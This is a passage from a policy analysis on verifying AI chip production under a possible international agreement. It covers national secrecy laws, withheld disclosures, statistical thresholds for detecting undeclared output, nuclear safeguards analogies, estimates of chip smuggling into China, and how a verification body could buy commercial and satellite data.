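South Korea's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*, translated by CSET, protects "national core technologies", including advanced memory. In July 2025 the government raised the maximum fine for leaking one abroad from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won, or about $5 million, according to Financial News' *National Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025). The revised law also covers people who introduce, broker or encourage a leak, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police to Launch Intensive Crackdown on Overseas Technology Leakage Crimes*. A consultant who pays Samsung engineers to talk to foreign clients could be at legal risk even without handling a document. The law firm Hwawoo says the intelligence service plans to treat unauthorized disclosure of sensitive information as serious espionage, following a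 change to the Criminal Act.

A dispute over workers' health shows how broadly "core technology" can be interpreted. In 2018 Banolim, a group that supports sick chip workers, asked for reports on working conditions at Samsung's factories from 1994 to 2015, seeking evidence that the work had caused leukemia and other illnesses. The labor ministry agreed to release them, and Samsung appealed. A trade ministry panel then found that the process names, chemicals and quantities in the reports would be enough to infer core technologies, according to Asia Business Daily. The newspaper's *Supreme Court Partially Rules in Favor of Banollim's Lawsuit* reports that an appeals commission withheld several items, including the monthly volume of chemicals. The Supreme Court ruled partly for Banolim in 2021.

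A verifier could estimate a factory's wafer output by dividing its monthly use of a chemical by the amount each wafer needs. A court that keeps the chemical volumes secret therefore also keeps the wafer count secret.

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to punish people who obtain trade secrets about "national core key technologies" for a foreign power. The government's first list, from December 2023, included chip production at 14 nm and below and some advanced packaging. In August 2025 prosecutors used the act against three people accused of stealing details of TSMC's 2 nm process.

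Taiwan's separate Trade Secrets Act protects commercial information as well as manufacturing techniques, so it can cover monthly wafer output if the company has taken reasonable steps to keep the figure secret. The Act can apply to someone who knowingly publishes a stolen secret, if that person meant to profit illegally or harm the owner. It could in principle be used against suppliers who tell reporters about TSMC's CoWoS orders, though the Taiwanese press was still publishing such figures in November 2026.

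| Country | Offense | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| China | Violating the rules on core national data | Fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan, possible loss of licenses |
| China | Giving data to a foreign court or police force without approval | Fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases |
| China | Espionage | Three years to life in prison, or death in the gravest cases |
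| South Korea | Leaking a national core technology for use abroad | At least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won |
| Taiwan | Obtaining core technology secrets for a foreign power | Five to 12 years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$100 million |

Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025) gives the South Korean prison term. The Chinese fines are small for a company the size of SMIC, which had $5.4 billion in revenue in 2021, but losing a license would be a significant penalty.

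### What chipmakers withheld from Washington

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department sent the industry a questionnaire. The department asked chipmakers about their process nodes, sales, inventories and order backlogs, and about the three largest customers for each product. Answers were voluntary, but Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said she could compel companies to respond.

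TSMC responded but said it had disclosed no customer-specific data. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly also left out customer information. Chipmakers promise their customers confidentiality, and a list of orders could reveal a customer's plans to its rivals. TSMC already published its revenue by node, so it evidently considered its customers' names more sensitive than its total output.

Production declarations could avoid some secrecy problems by leaving out customers' names. But the name mattered in the Sophgo case, because TSMC's wafer count was accurate while the customer's story was false. A treaty body would probably have to collect names in confidence and publish only totals. The Commerce Department did something similar in January 2022, when it combined more than 150 responses and reported that chip buyers' median inventory had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

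### New disclosures

Nvidia, Amazon and Cambricon have published chip counts since late 2025. Nvidia and Amazon did so voluntarily and could stop. Cambricon has less choice, because China's securities regulator requires listed companies that mainly sell goods to report how much they made, sold and held in stock.

Companies must also publish a prospectus when they list. Moore Threads and MetaX, two Chinese designers of AI chips, listed in Shanghai in December 2025. CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM and a possible supplier of HBM, applied to list there the same month. A Shanghai prospectus normally covers several years of output, sales and major customers. But rules in force since July 2025 allow listed companies to leave out state secrets and some commercial secrets, and Huawei is not listed.

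### Whether a withdrawal is evidence

Governments sometimes stop publishing a number because it looks bad. The Council on Foreign Relations gives the example of China's youth unemployment rate. A verifier might therefore treat the loss of a production figure as a sign of cheating. The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest companies withdraw figures too:

new odds of cheating = old odds × (chance that a cheat withdraws the figure ÷ chance that an honest company does)

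Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a company is hiding chips. If half of companies that hide chips would withdraw a given figure, compared with a tenth of honest companies, a withdrawal raises that chance to about 9 percent. This is high enough to justify asking the company about the withdrawal, but far too low to justify accusing it of hiding chips.

A withdrawal is also weak evidence of whether output is rising or falling. SMIC apparently hid its FinFET revenue in 2020 because it was small, and then dropped the merged category after it had grown sixfold in a year.

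A verifier needs a record of what was previously public to notice withdrawals. Brussee and von Carnap (2024), in *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China*, built such a record for Chinese policy documents. They found that the State Council, China's cabinet, published 88 percent of its documents in 2015 and 68 percent in 2022. For science policy, they dated each document by its first mention in another document. This method can also reveal documents the government never released.

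Their results also show how easily a verifier could mistake a broken link for a withdrawn document. Within two years, 22 percent of links to policy documents had stopped working, mostly because websites had become inaccessible or been redesigned. In only 2 percent of cases was the document missing from a site that otherwise still worked. The rate of withdrawal also varied by subject. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of published court judgments fell by 63 percent, while the number of official statistical indicators fell by only 3.2 percent.

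For chips, the record would be a list of every relevant data series, with its publisher, definition, schedule and last value, plus a saved copy of each release. It should also cover companies outside the AI chip business, to show how often firms change their reports for ordinary reasons. The verifier would have to start the record before an agreement took effect, because a company that expected one could withdraw its figures early.

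### A minimum of public reporting

An agreement could make some of these figures compulsory. The Chinese securities rule is a good starting point because the quantities made, sold and held in stock should balance, apart from losses. A treaty could require these quantities every quarter for logic wafers at each advanced node, HBM stacks and finished AI chips. It would have to cover unlisted and state-owned firms, which stock-exchange rules don't reach. It should also require any company that changes a definition to publish figures under both the old and new definitions for a year, so that they could still be compared after a change like SMIC's switch to wafer sizes.

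Each party would also have to change its laws so that publishing these figures could not count as leaking a secret. Otherwise a Chinese or Korean company might have to choose between breaking the treaty and breaking the law at home.

Companies would have reason to object to publishing even national totals. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging in Taiwan, so Taiwan's total would come close to revealing the company's CoWoS output, which customers could use when negotiating prices. The Dutch government gave much the same reason for withholding its export data. Publishing the figures six months late would reduce the harm, and the treaty body could still receive them on time.

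Under compulsory reporting, a company could still publish a false number, but a listed company would be telling the same lie to its shareholders and its securities regulator. They could sue or fine it without relying on the treaty.

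## How much undeclared production public data could detect

Even if every company published honest figures, an outside estimate would almost never equal the declared number. Suppose a state declares it made a million AI chips last year and an analyst estimates 1.3 million. The state may have hidden 300,000 chips, or the analyst may have assumed too low a price per chip. A verifier needs a rule, agreed in advance, for how large a gap is suspicious.

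### A test for one declaration

A simple rule is to flag a declaration when the outside estimate exceeds it by more than error would normally explain. The false alarm rate is the chance of flagging an honest declaration, and the detection probability is the chance of flagging a false one. The detection probability rises with the number of chips the state left out. Requiring a larger gap reduces false alarms but also lowers the detection probability.

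Errors in chip estimates are roughly proportional, so it is easiest to work with logarithms. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error in the natural logarithm of the estimate. A normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations 5 percent of the time, so for a 5 percent false alarm rate the verifier flags a declaration when:

ln(estimate ÷ declared output) > 1.645σ

To trigger a flag 95 percent of the time, true output has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above that line:

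true output ÷ declared output = e^(3.29σ)

The thresholds that follow are original calculations from these formulas, not published findings. They assume that the estimate is right on average.

Epoch AI puts most of its 90% intervals at about 1.5 times in either direction. Dividing ln 1.5 by 1.645 gives a σ of about 0.25, and the formula then gives a ratio of 2.25. A state that declared a million chips would have to make 2.25 million before a verifier with one such estimate could be 95 percent sure of flagging it. Smaller omissions would usually get through:

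| True output ÷ declared output | One estimate | Three estimates, errors half correlated | Three independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 1.25 | 23% | 30% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 64% | 89% |
| 2 | 88% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 2.25 | 95% | 99% | Over 99% |

With one estimate, the verifier would be only twice as likely to flag a state that made 10 percent more than it declared as to flag an honest state.

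There is a shortcut for any published 90% interval. At these two error rates, the threshold is the top of the interval divided by the bottom. For Epoch AI's estimates of individual chips, this gives:

| Estimate | 90% interval | Threshold, as a multiple of declared output |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300, third quarter of 2025 | 461,000–638,000 | 1.4 |
| Google TPU v6e, same quarter | 563,000–921,000 | 1.6 |
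| Amazon Trainium2, total to the end of 2025 | 1.3 million–2.7 million | 2.1 |
| Google TPU v7, third quarter of 2025 | 24,000–78,000 | 3.3 |

Even for the B300, the best of these, a company could omit more than 200,000 chips from one quarter's declaration before detection became likely. The real thresholds may be higher, since Epoch AI's first Trainium2 estimate was off by more than its usual interval.

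The false alarm rate also has to suit the number of declarations. If 20 honest factories each filed a declaration every quarter, a 5 percent rate would produce about four false alarms a year. A 1 percent rate would produce fewer than one a year, but it would raise the threshold for a single estimate from 2.25 to about 2.7.

Most flags could be false even when the test works as designed. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 declarations hide enough chips to give the verifier a 95 percent chance of flagging each one, and that the verifier wrongly flags 5 percent of honest declarations. It would flag 19 of the 20 false declarations and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so 28 percent of the flags would be correct. A flag, like a withdrawn disclosure, therefore justifies questioning the chipmaker but not imposing sanctions.

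### Estimates that share their errors

Averaging several estimates helps most if their errors are independent. Averaging three independent estimates, each with the usual interval, reduces σ to about 0.14 and the threshold from 2.25 to 1.6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls only to about 1.9. Adding more estimates with the same correlation could not bring it below about 1.8, which is still higher than the threshold with three independent estimates.

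Detecting undeclared output of 10 percent would require a σ of about 3 percent. A verifier would need more than 70 independent estimates of the usual quality, and the industry doesn't have that many independent sources. A better kind of evidence would help far more than additional estimates. For instance, a production estimate based on a hundred random serial numbers from one unbroken series would have a typical error of about 1 percent.

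Several estimates can also be wrong at the same time because a state has falsified the figures behind them. An analyst might estimate a company's output separately from its revenue, its inventory and its reported purchases. All three figures come from the company, so if its accounts leave out the hidden chips, all three estimates will tend to agree with the false declaration.

Averaging estimates can make the test worse when some of them rely on falsified accounts. Suppose a state makes 2.25 times what it declares, and the verifier has two estimates based on the state's falsified accounts and one based on foreign suppliers' records. The foreign estimate alone would trigger a flag 95 percent of the time, but the average of all three, judged by the rule for independent estimates, would trigger one only about 60 percent of the time.

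The verifier should therefore also test the foreign estimate on its own. Testing all three estimates separately would raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 5 to 14 percent, so a sensible compromise is to group the estimates by whose records they depend on and run one test for each group.

### Errors that persist from year to year

Averaging over several years would reduce only some kinds of error in a verifier's estimates. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects civilian nuclear plants, distinguishes random errors, which vary between measurements and shrink with repetition, from systematic errors, which stay the same however many measurements are taken.

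Suppose a factory's output is constant and a verifier adds up five annual estimates. The threshold for the five-year total falls from 2.25 to about 1.4 if each year's error is independent, but only to about 1.9 if half of the variance comes from an error that persists from year to year. If the whole error persists, the threshold stays at 2.25.

Many errors in chip estimates probably persist from year to year. A large customer's secret discount, for example, would make analysts undercount chips every year until someone revealed it. Some analysts also choose cautious assumptions on purpose. Patel and colleagues say their forecasts for Huawei use conservative yields and a conservative rate of yield improvement. Caution is reasonable in a forecast, but a verifier who used those yields every year would tend to undercount chips each time.

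Rapid growth makes averaging even less useful. If output doubles each year, more than half of a five-year total comes from the last year. Averaging would then reduce independent errors by about 40 percent, compared with 55 percent if output were constant.

One remedy is to compare growth instead of totals. If estimates are always 15 percent too low, that error cancels when the verifier divides this year's estimate by last year's, although the random errors in both years remain. The comparison could reveal a state that began hiding chips in the third year of an agreement, but it would miss one that had hidden the same share from the start.

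The IAEA's remedy is calibration, which means measuring an object whose contents are known and correcting for the difference. The nearest equivalent for chips is a company that publishes its unit count, as Cambricon does. But Cambricon and Huawei may give their customers different discounts, so a correction that works for one company could be wrong for the other.

### How nuclear inspectors handle the same problem

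For decades, nuclear inspectors have balanced stocks, additions and removals for each plant and period, as an inspector would for a chip factory. They call the difference between the expected and measured stock "material unaccounted for" (MUF).

MUF should be zero at a plant that handles only sealed items, such as fuel rods, but some MUF is normal at a plant that handles powders and liquids, because no measurement is exact. Inspectors combine the errors of all the measurements into a standard error for MUF, then check whether the observed MUF is too large for measurement error to explain. The IAEA generally sets the false alarm rate low, for example at 1 percent.

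Finished chips can be counted individually, so an inspector inside a factory could expect every one to be accounted for. An outsider's estimate based on revenue and wafer prices typically has an error of about 25 percent. That is about 25 times the 1 percent measurement error the IAEA expects for plutonium reprocessing. For a uranium enrichment plant, the IAEA expects an error of 0.2 percent.

The agency also defines how much missing material matters. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

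Even a 1 percent error can be too large for that purpose. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) cites a calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. The calculation uses the same factor of 3.29, for 95 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms. With one inventory a year, the smallest loss of plutonium that inspectors could reliably detect was 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. One significant quantity was only about 0.1 percent of the plutonium the plant would process in a year.

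For a time the IAEA judged itself by a looser goal, based on what its instruments could detect at a given plant. It later dropped that goal, which Lyman suggests could be seen as a way to hide how poor the measurements were. The parties to a chip agreement could be similarly tempted to define a significant omission as whatever analysts can find.

Small losses can also add up. CNIC's *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* points out that material unaccounted for (MUF) could stay below one significant quantity each year and still exceed it over several years. Similarly, a chip factory that hid 2 percent of its output every quarter could accumulate a significant number of chips even if each quarter's gap were too small to detect. The verifier should therefore keep a running total of the gaps as well as test each declaration, though a persistent error would also build up in that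 total.

#### Two ways to hide a loss

The IAEA distinguishes two ways to conceal missing material. In "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), the plant removes material without falsifying its records and relies on the loss being mistaken for measurement error. In "diversion into D", it falsifies the records so that the material still appears to be there. Inspectors can detect the second method only by taking their own measurements of the containers and comparing them with the plant's figures.

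A chipmaker could record its wafers and finished chips accurately and let the hidden chips pass as an unexplained loss, or it could remove them from its accounts altogether. Better statistics would help a verifier detect the first method, but detecting the second requires evidence that the chipmaker doesn't control, such as the memory makers' delivery records.

#### What happens after an alarm

The nuclear cases also show how long an alarm can take to resolve. By 1994 a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai, in Japan, had about 69 kilograms of MUF. Much of it appeared to be powder stuck inside the equipment, but the instrument for measuring that powder had an error of about 15 percent, too large to rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million removing and cleaning old equipment and installing replacements. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

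In 2003 Japan disclosed a cumulative gap of 206 kilograms at the reprocessing plant on the same site. A few months later it attributed 147 kilograms to waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kilograms unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know those amounts so precisely. A chipmaker that attributed a gap in its accounts to scrap or storage would raise the same doubt.

Material accounting has worked better as an early warning, though a slow one. At Britain's Thorp plant, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Accounting staff noticed a discrepancy eight months after the leak began, before the safety instruments indicated a problem.

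### How many chips would matter

Nobody has agreed on a significant quantity for AI chips. One starting point is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would limit an unmonitored cluster to 16 H100s and a training run to 10²⁴ operations. The Institute for Progress gives an H100's peak rate as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 40 percent of that rate, 16 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

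A state that wanted to train a model quickly would want more chips. Scher and Thiergart use 5,000 chips as an example of a modest site that could join others in one large training run. At the same 40 percent utilization, 5,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in about ten months.

If a state declares a million chips, an undeclared 5,000 would be 0.5 percent of that total. To detect that reliably, a verifier would need a σ of about 0.15 percent, slightly lower than the IAEA expects at an enrichment plant. With the usual outside estimate, the smallest reliably detectable omission is 1.25 million chips, enough for 250 sites with 5,000 chips each. Public data could therefore reveal a large hidden industry, but it could reveal a hidden training project only if the project depended on that industry.

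Timing also limits what public data can detect. The IAEA pairs each significant quantity with a detection time, and for separated plutonium the goal has traditionally been one month. Company accounts come out every quarter, weeks after the quarter ends. By then, 5,000 hidden chips could have been used for many prohibited runs. Outside estimates are better suited to detecting a state's accumulation of chips, because accumulation takes longer.

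A percentage limit would also represent very different amounts of production in different countries. By the Institute for Progress's figures for 2025, ten percent of American production would be 2.5 to 10 times China's entire output, so if each side could hide a tenth of its chips, China would have much more to worry about. A limit set as a fixed amount of computing power would be fairer, but it would require far more precise estimates of American output than of Chinese output.

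The amount would also need regular revision. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that more efficient algorithms could let a permitted training run produce a capability that the limit was meant to prevent. For the same reason, a hidden stock of chips that is harmless today could become dangerous without growing.

Statistics cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. According to *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the advisers who proposed the IAEA's goals in 1977 called them provisional guidelines, not requirements.

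Governments might reasonably accept more false alarms than the IAEA does. Lyman argued that people tolerate false alarms at airports because missing a real attack would be so much worse. Accepting a false alarm rate of 20 percent would lower the threshold for one chip estimate from 2.25 to about 1.8. That would still leave room to hide 800,000 chips behind a declared million, and one honest declaration in five would lead to an inquiry.

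### Whether intelligence agencies could get within 5 percent

Governments have sources that outsiders lack. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate how many chips a rival has to within 5 percent, which would be good enough for a basic agreement to reduce them. He doesn't expect states to start hiding chips until fairly late, so ordinary business records would still exist. States that wanted an agreement could also help by proving how many chips they had.

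A critic replied that SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differ by 50 percent on Huawei's 2025 output, and doubted that American or Chinese intelligence would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. China might also reasonably distrust American chipmakers' records, especially if the two sides had to negotiate quickly.

The critic's other point was that a small error matters more after a deep cut. Suppose a state has 100 chips on the books and five hidden ones. If an agreement removes 90 percent of the known chips, ten remain, and the five hidden ones bring the total to 15. That is 50 percent more than intended. In general:

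excess after the cut = hidden chips as a share of the known stock ÷ share of the known stock that remains

The same five chips would be an excess of 10 percent after a 50 percent cut and 500 percent after a 99 percent cut. To keep the excess below 10 percent after a 90 percent cut, the verifier would have to detect hidden chips equal to 1 percent of the stock. That requires a σ of about 0.3 percent, the value the IAEA expects at a uranium fuel factory.

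If Greenblatt's 5 percent is a 90% interval, it corresponds to a threshold of about 10 percent. That would be a large improvement on public estimates and probably enough for a modest cut or a cap on production, but not for the cut in the critic's example.

The evidence on whether agencies could achieve it is mixed. Forecasters counted different things as Huawei's output, and an agency with good sources could resolve those differences. But Huawei was already hiding its purchases of TSMC's dies in 2023, when it had no treaty to evade. Greenblatt's assumption that concealment will start late therefore looks weakest for China, where an American agency would most need it to hold.

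In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that a well-run Chinese effort could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of the diversion.

### Chips smuggled into China

Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how well outsiders can count chips that someone is trying to hide. Smuggled chips would be missing from any estimate of China's stock based on legal imports and domestic output, although they are not undeclared production.

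Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. By the shortcut above, a verifier with an estimate this uncertain could reliably flag a declaration of smuggled chips only if the true number was about 5.5 times the declared number.

Epoch AI used two methods to reach its figure. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips with the combined computing power of 282,000 H100s. Two cases, Megaspeed and an alleged scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for almost 90 percent of that computing power. Not all the allegations are proven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

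Epoch AI then had to guess what share of all smuggling has been detected. Its estimates ranged from 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess affects the result more than any other input. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent.

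The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed 20 to 200 sellers, each selling at a rate of 204 to 12,000 chips a year for most of the year. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first method. The two intervals overlap widely, so the agreement is weaker than the medians suggest.

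Epoch AI also had to account for correlated errors. It divided 2025 into three periods because the rules on selling Nvidia's H20 changed during the year. When it drew a separate random error for each period, the errors partly cancelled and the range for the whole year became too narrow. It fixed this by adding an error that all three periods shared.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

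Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips, which is fairly close to the CNAS figure. However, Epoch AI based much of its seller model on CNAS's, and a third estimate, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure, so the three are not fully independent. The agreement is also weaker for computing power. Epoch AI's 2024 figure is 54 percent above CNAS's because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers brought in more H100s and H200s and fewer of the older A100s.

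Uncertainty about smuggling makes China's total stock of AI computing power uncertain by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. Even if that figure is exactly right, the total is about 1.5 million with the low smuggling estimate and 2.8 million with the high one. If China declared 1.5 million, the declaration could be complete or could leave out almost half of the country's AI computing power.

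## How a verification body could buy and use commercial data

A gap between a declaration and an outside estimate matters only if someone has the authority to ask about it. The IAEA has had that authority over civilian nuclear programs for decades, and it combines states' declarations and its own inspections with information it buys or finds elsewhere.

### How the IAEA uses outside information

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information: what a state reports about itself, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including open sources and what governments volunteer about one another. Analysts compare the three streams for each country about once a year.

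The agency built its own database of open sources. Software searches the web twice a day for news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts that match nuclear keywords, then tags each item by country and facility. Each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI now, because they wouldn't need any state's consent.

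The IAEA also uses trade data and commercial satellite images. The images include radar images and images from satellites that pass over the same place often, and staff can choose them directly from a supplier's online catalogue, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). National intelligence agencies also give it tips, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of the IAEA's system. An earlier version, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

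#### A warehouse in Tehran

In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a secret "atomic warehouse" in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. From early November, commercial satellite images showed IAEA analysts that someone was scraping and landscaping the site. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran said no nuclear activity or storage had ever taken place there.

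The images gave the agency a reason to hurry, but the evidence of nuclear material came from the samples. In a more recent case, inspectors could not follow up on what the images showed. On February 6, 2026, the agency told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and asked to inspect. Iran refused the same day. Four months later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could not give the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile.

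#### Tankers bound for North Korea

UN sanctions limit North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year. Until April 2024 a UN panel of experts checked compliance, partly by tracking tankers with commercial shipping databases and satellite images. A satellite image can show a tanker in port but not how much oil is in it. The panel therefore published estimates for tankers one-third, half and 90 percent full, so the highest estimate was 2.7 times the lowest.

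Even the lowest estimate for 2019 was above the limit, so the violation was large enough for a crude method to detect. China and Russia disputed the estimates and asked for more evidence. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, and eleven countries later set up a replacement outside the UN. A chip agreement would need a verification body that no single party could shut down by veto.

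### What a chip verification body could buy

Most of the sources that earlier sections relied on are for sale, and some satellite images and company records are free.

| Data | What it can show about production | Price and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator and capacity models | Estimated chips, wafers, packages and memory, by company and quarter | On request |
| Teardown reports | A chip's designer, factory, die area and memory | Usually on request, for the client's own use |
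| Shipment records | Buyers, sellers and quantities, in countries that release them | Usually by subscription, with limits on republishing |
| Corporate-ownership data | Whether a customer belongs to another company | Basic records free to reuse, fuller ones on request |
| Optical images | When a factory went up or expanded, and traffic around it | Free at 10-meter resolution, sharper images by contract |
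| Thermal images | Whether a large plant is giving off heat | Free at about 100 meters, sharper images by contract |
| Radar images | Construction, even at night or under cloud | Free from Europe's Sentinel-1, sharper images by contract |

The free ownership records come from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which publishes the parent companies that firms report. A front company would probably not report its real parent, so a verifier would also need the commercial databases.

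SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* covers more than 85 products from 22 vendors, with quarterly history from 2021 and forecasts to 2030. Clients receive an Excel workbook and dashboard access. SemiAnalysis makes two counts of each product, one from wafer starts, packaging orders and memory plans, and one from separately tracked shipments, then reconciles them. A verifier should ask for both unreconciled counts, because undeclared chips might appear as production with no matching shipments, and reconciliation could remove that discrepancy.

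The verifier should also check which chips a model leaves out. For Huawei, the public product list includes only the Ascend 910B and 910C, although Epoch AI expects the newer 950PR to make up half of Huawei's output in 2026.

#### What satellite images can and cannot show

The sharpest commercial satellite images have a resolution of about 30 centimeters. Analysts can't use them to count AI chips, which are smaller than that and kept indoors, but they can see when builders cleared the land for a factory, when they closed the roof, and when cooling equipment and gas tanks arrived. These dates help test a claim that a factory has not started production. The images could also reveal a plant missing from a declaration by showing a new building of the right kind.

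Free satellite images are good enough for some of this work. A factory building 200 meters on each side covers about 400 pixels in an image from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. That is enough to date the building's construction, but not to identify most of the equipment on its roof.

Thermal images are a poor guide to how much a chip factory makes. Cleanrooms need air at a steady temperature day and night, so a half-empty production line may give off nearly as much heat as a full one. The heat also doesn't depend on whether the chips are for phones or AI. Radar is useful mainly because it works through clouds, and Taiwan and southern China are often cloudy.

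Prices for frequent satellite images of many sites are mostly private. SatNews' *Planet Labs Secures Seven-Figure Agricultural Data Contract with Scottish Government* (2026) gives a rough indication of their scale. A chip verifier would have far less land to watch but might want sharper images.

### When a supplier's government objects

Many of the best suppliers are American, and the US government can restrict what they sell. For a few days in March 2025, it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through a US government program.

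The restrictions in 2026 have been longer and broader. On March 9, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the California company Planet Labs told customers it was delaying new images of Iran, the Persian Gulf and nearby conflict zones by 14 days (CBS News, *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery*). On April 4 it said it would withhold them indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do so (Shakil 2026, Reuters). The company's email, quoted by the Free Press Journal, said the government had asked providers to act "voluntarily". Another American supplier, Vantor, told Gohd (*'It probably will start a precedent'*) that it had restricted images of parts of the region without a specific government request.

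*Breaking Orbital Silence* (SatNews, 2026) reported in July that Planet had restored its Middle East images. But in late November, *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (Euronews, 2026) described limits at Washington's request that also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), the researcher Ollie Ballinger says companies comply because the US government is their biggest customer.

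The IAEA seems to have kept at least some access to commercial satellite images in March. Iran reported an attack on a heavy water plant on March 27, and the agency saw the damage on images two days later, although Planet was delaying its images by 14 days. The agency must have had another supplier or an exemption from the delay. A chip verifier should arrange both a second supplier and an exemption in advance.

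*The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the *Washington Post* located 128 satellite images released by Iranian state-linked media and checked 109 of them against free European images from Sentinel-2. The newspaper documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Sentinel-2's 10-meter resolution was enough for this because destroyed buildings are large, but it is too coarse to show a delivery of chipmaking tools.

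A verification body could reduce its dependence on one government by buying from suppliers in Europe and Asia as well as the United States. It could also reserve satellite time. Germany's interior ministry has bought exclusive use of satellite capacity and a data platform hosted in Europe, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026). Hosting the data in Europe protects Germany's access to images it has already received, but it is less clear whether it protects access to new ones, because the parent company is American. The body should therefore keep its own copy of every image it receives.

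Orders can also reveal a verifier's suspicions. If the verifier suddenly asks for daily images of one factory, the supplier will know which factory it suspects, and the supplier's government may too. The verifier could avoid this by ordering images of every relevant factory on the same schedule.

The same dependence affects other kinds of data. SemiAnalysis is American, and China has banned the Canadian firm TechInsights. Chinese officials could reasonably object to an accusation based only on these firms' work, as American officials could to one based on Chinese data. The body could require estimates from firms in more than one geopolitical bloc and hire analysts of several nationalities to examine them. It should pay for this from its regular budget. The IAEA funds inspections that way, but it increasingly relies on extra contributions from member states to improve its capabilities, which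 could give donors influence over what it buys.

### Conflicts of interest and secret methods

SemiAnalysis says the users of its model include semiconductor companies and hyperscalers. A verifier could therefore buy estimates of a company's output from a firm that the company pays. Vendors should have to disclose such clients, along with any investments in chip companies.

A chipmaker that can buy the verifier's main source can see roughly how many chips the verifier expects it to declare, and could hide any output above that number. The verifier's in-house analysts could make this harder by combining several vendors' raw data into an estimate that no outsider has seen. Before the declaration arrives, they could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the estimate, which would not reveal the estimate itself. Anyone could later check the fingerprint against the full calculation to confirm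 that the analysts had not adjusted their estimate.

Vendors keep their methods secret because their business depends on them, and some of their sources would lose their jobs if named. This secrecy would prevent an accused state from examining the evidence against it. Daley suggests that tests of a verification system should have disclosed funding, independent replication and published uncertainty ranges, and that a jointly trusted panel should handle the sensitive parts, protecting the methods and releasing its conclusions. The same arrangement could work for a vendor's model, with auditors from both sides checking its calculations and the number of separate sources behind each input.

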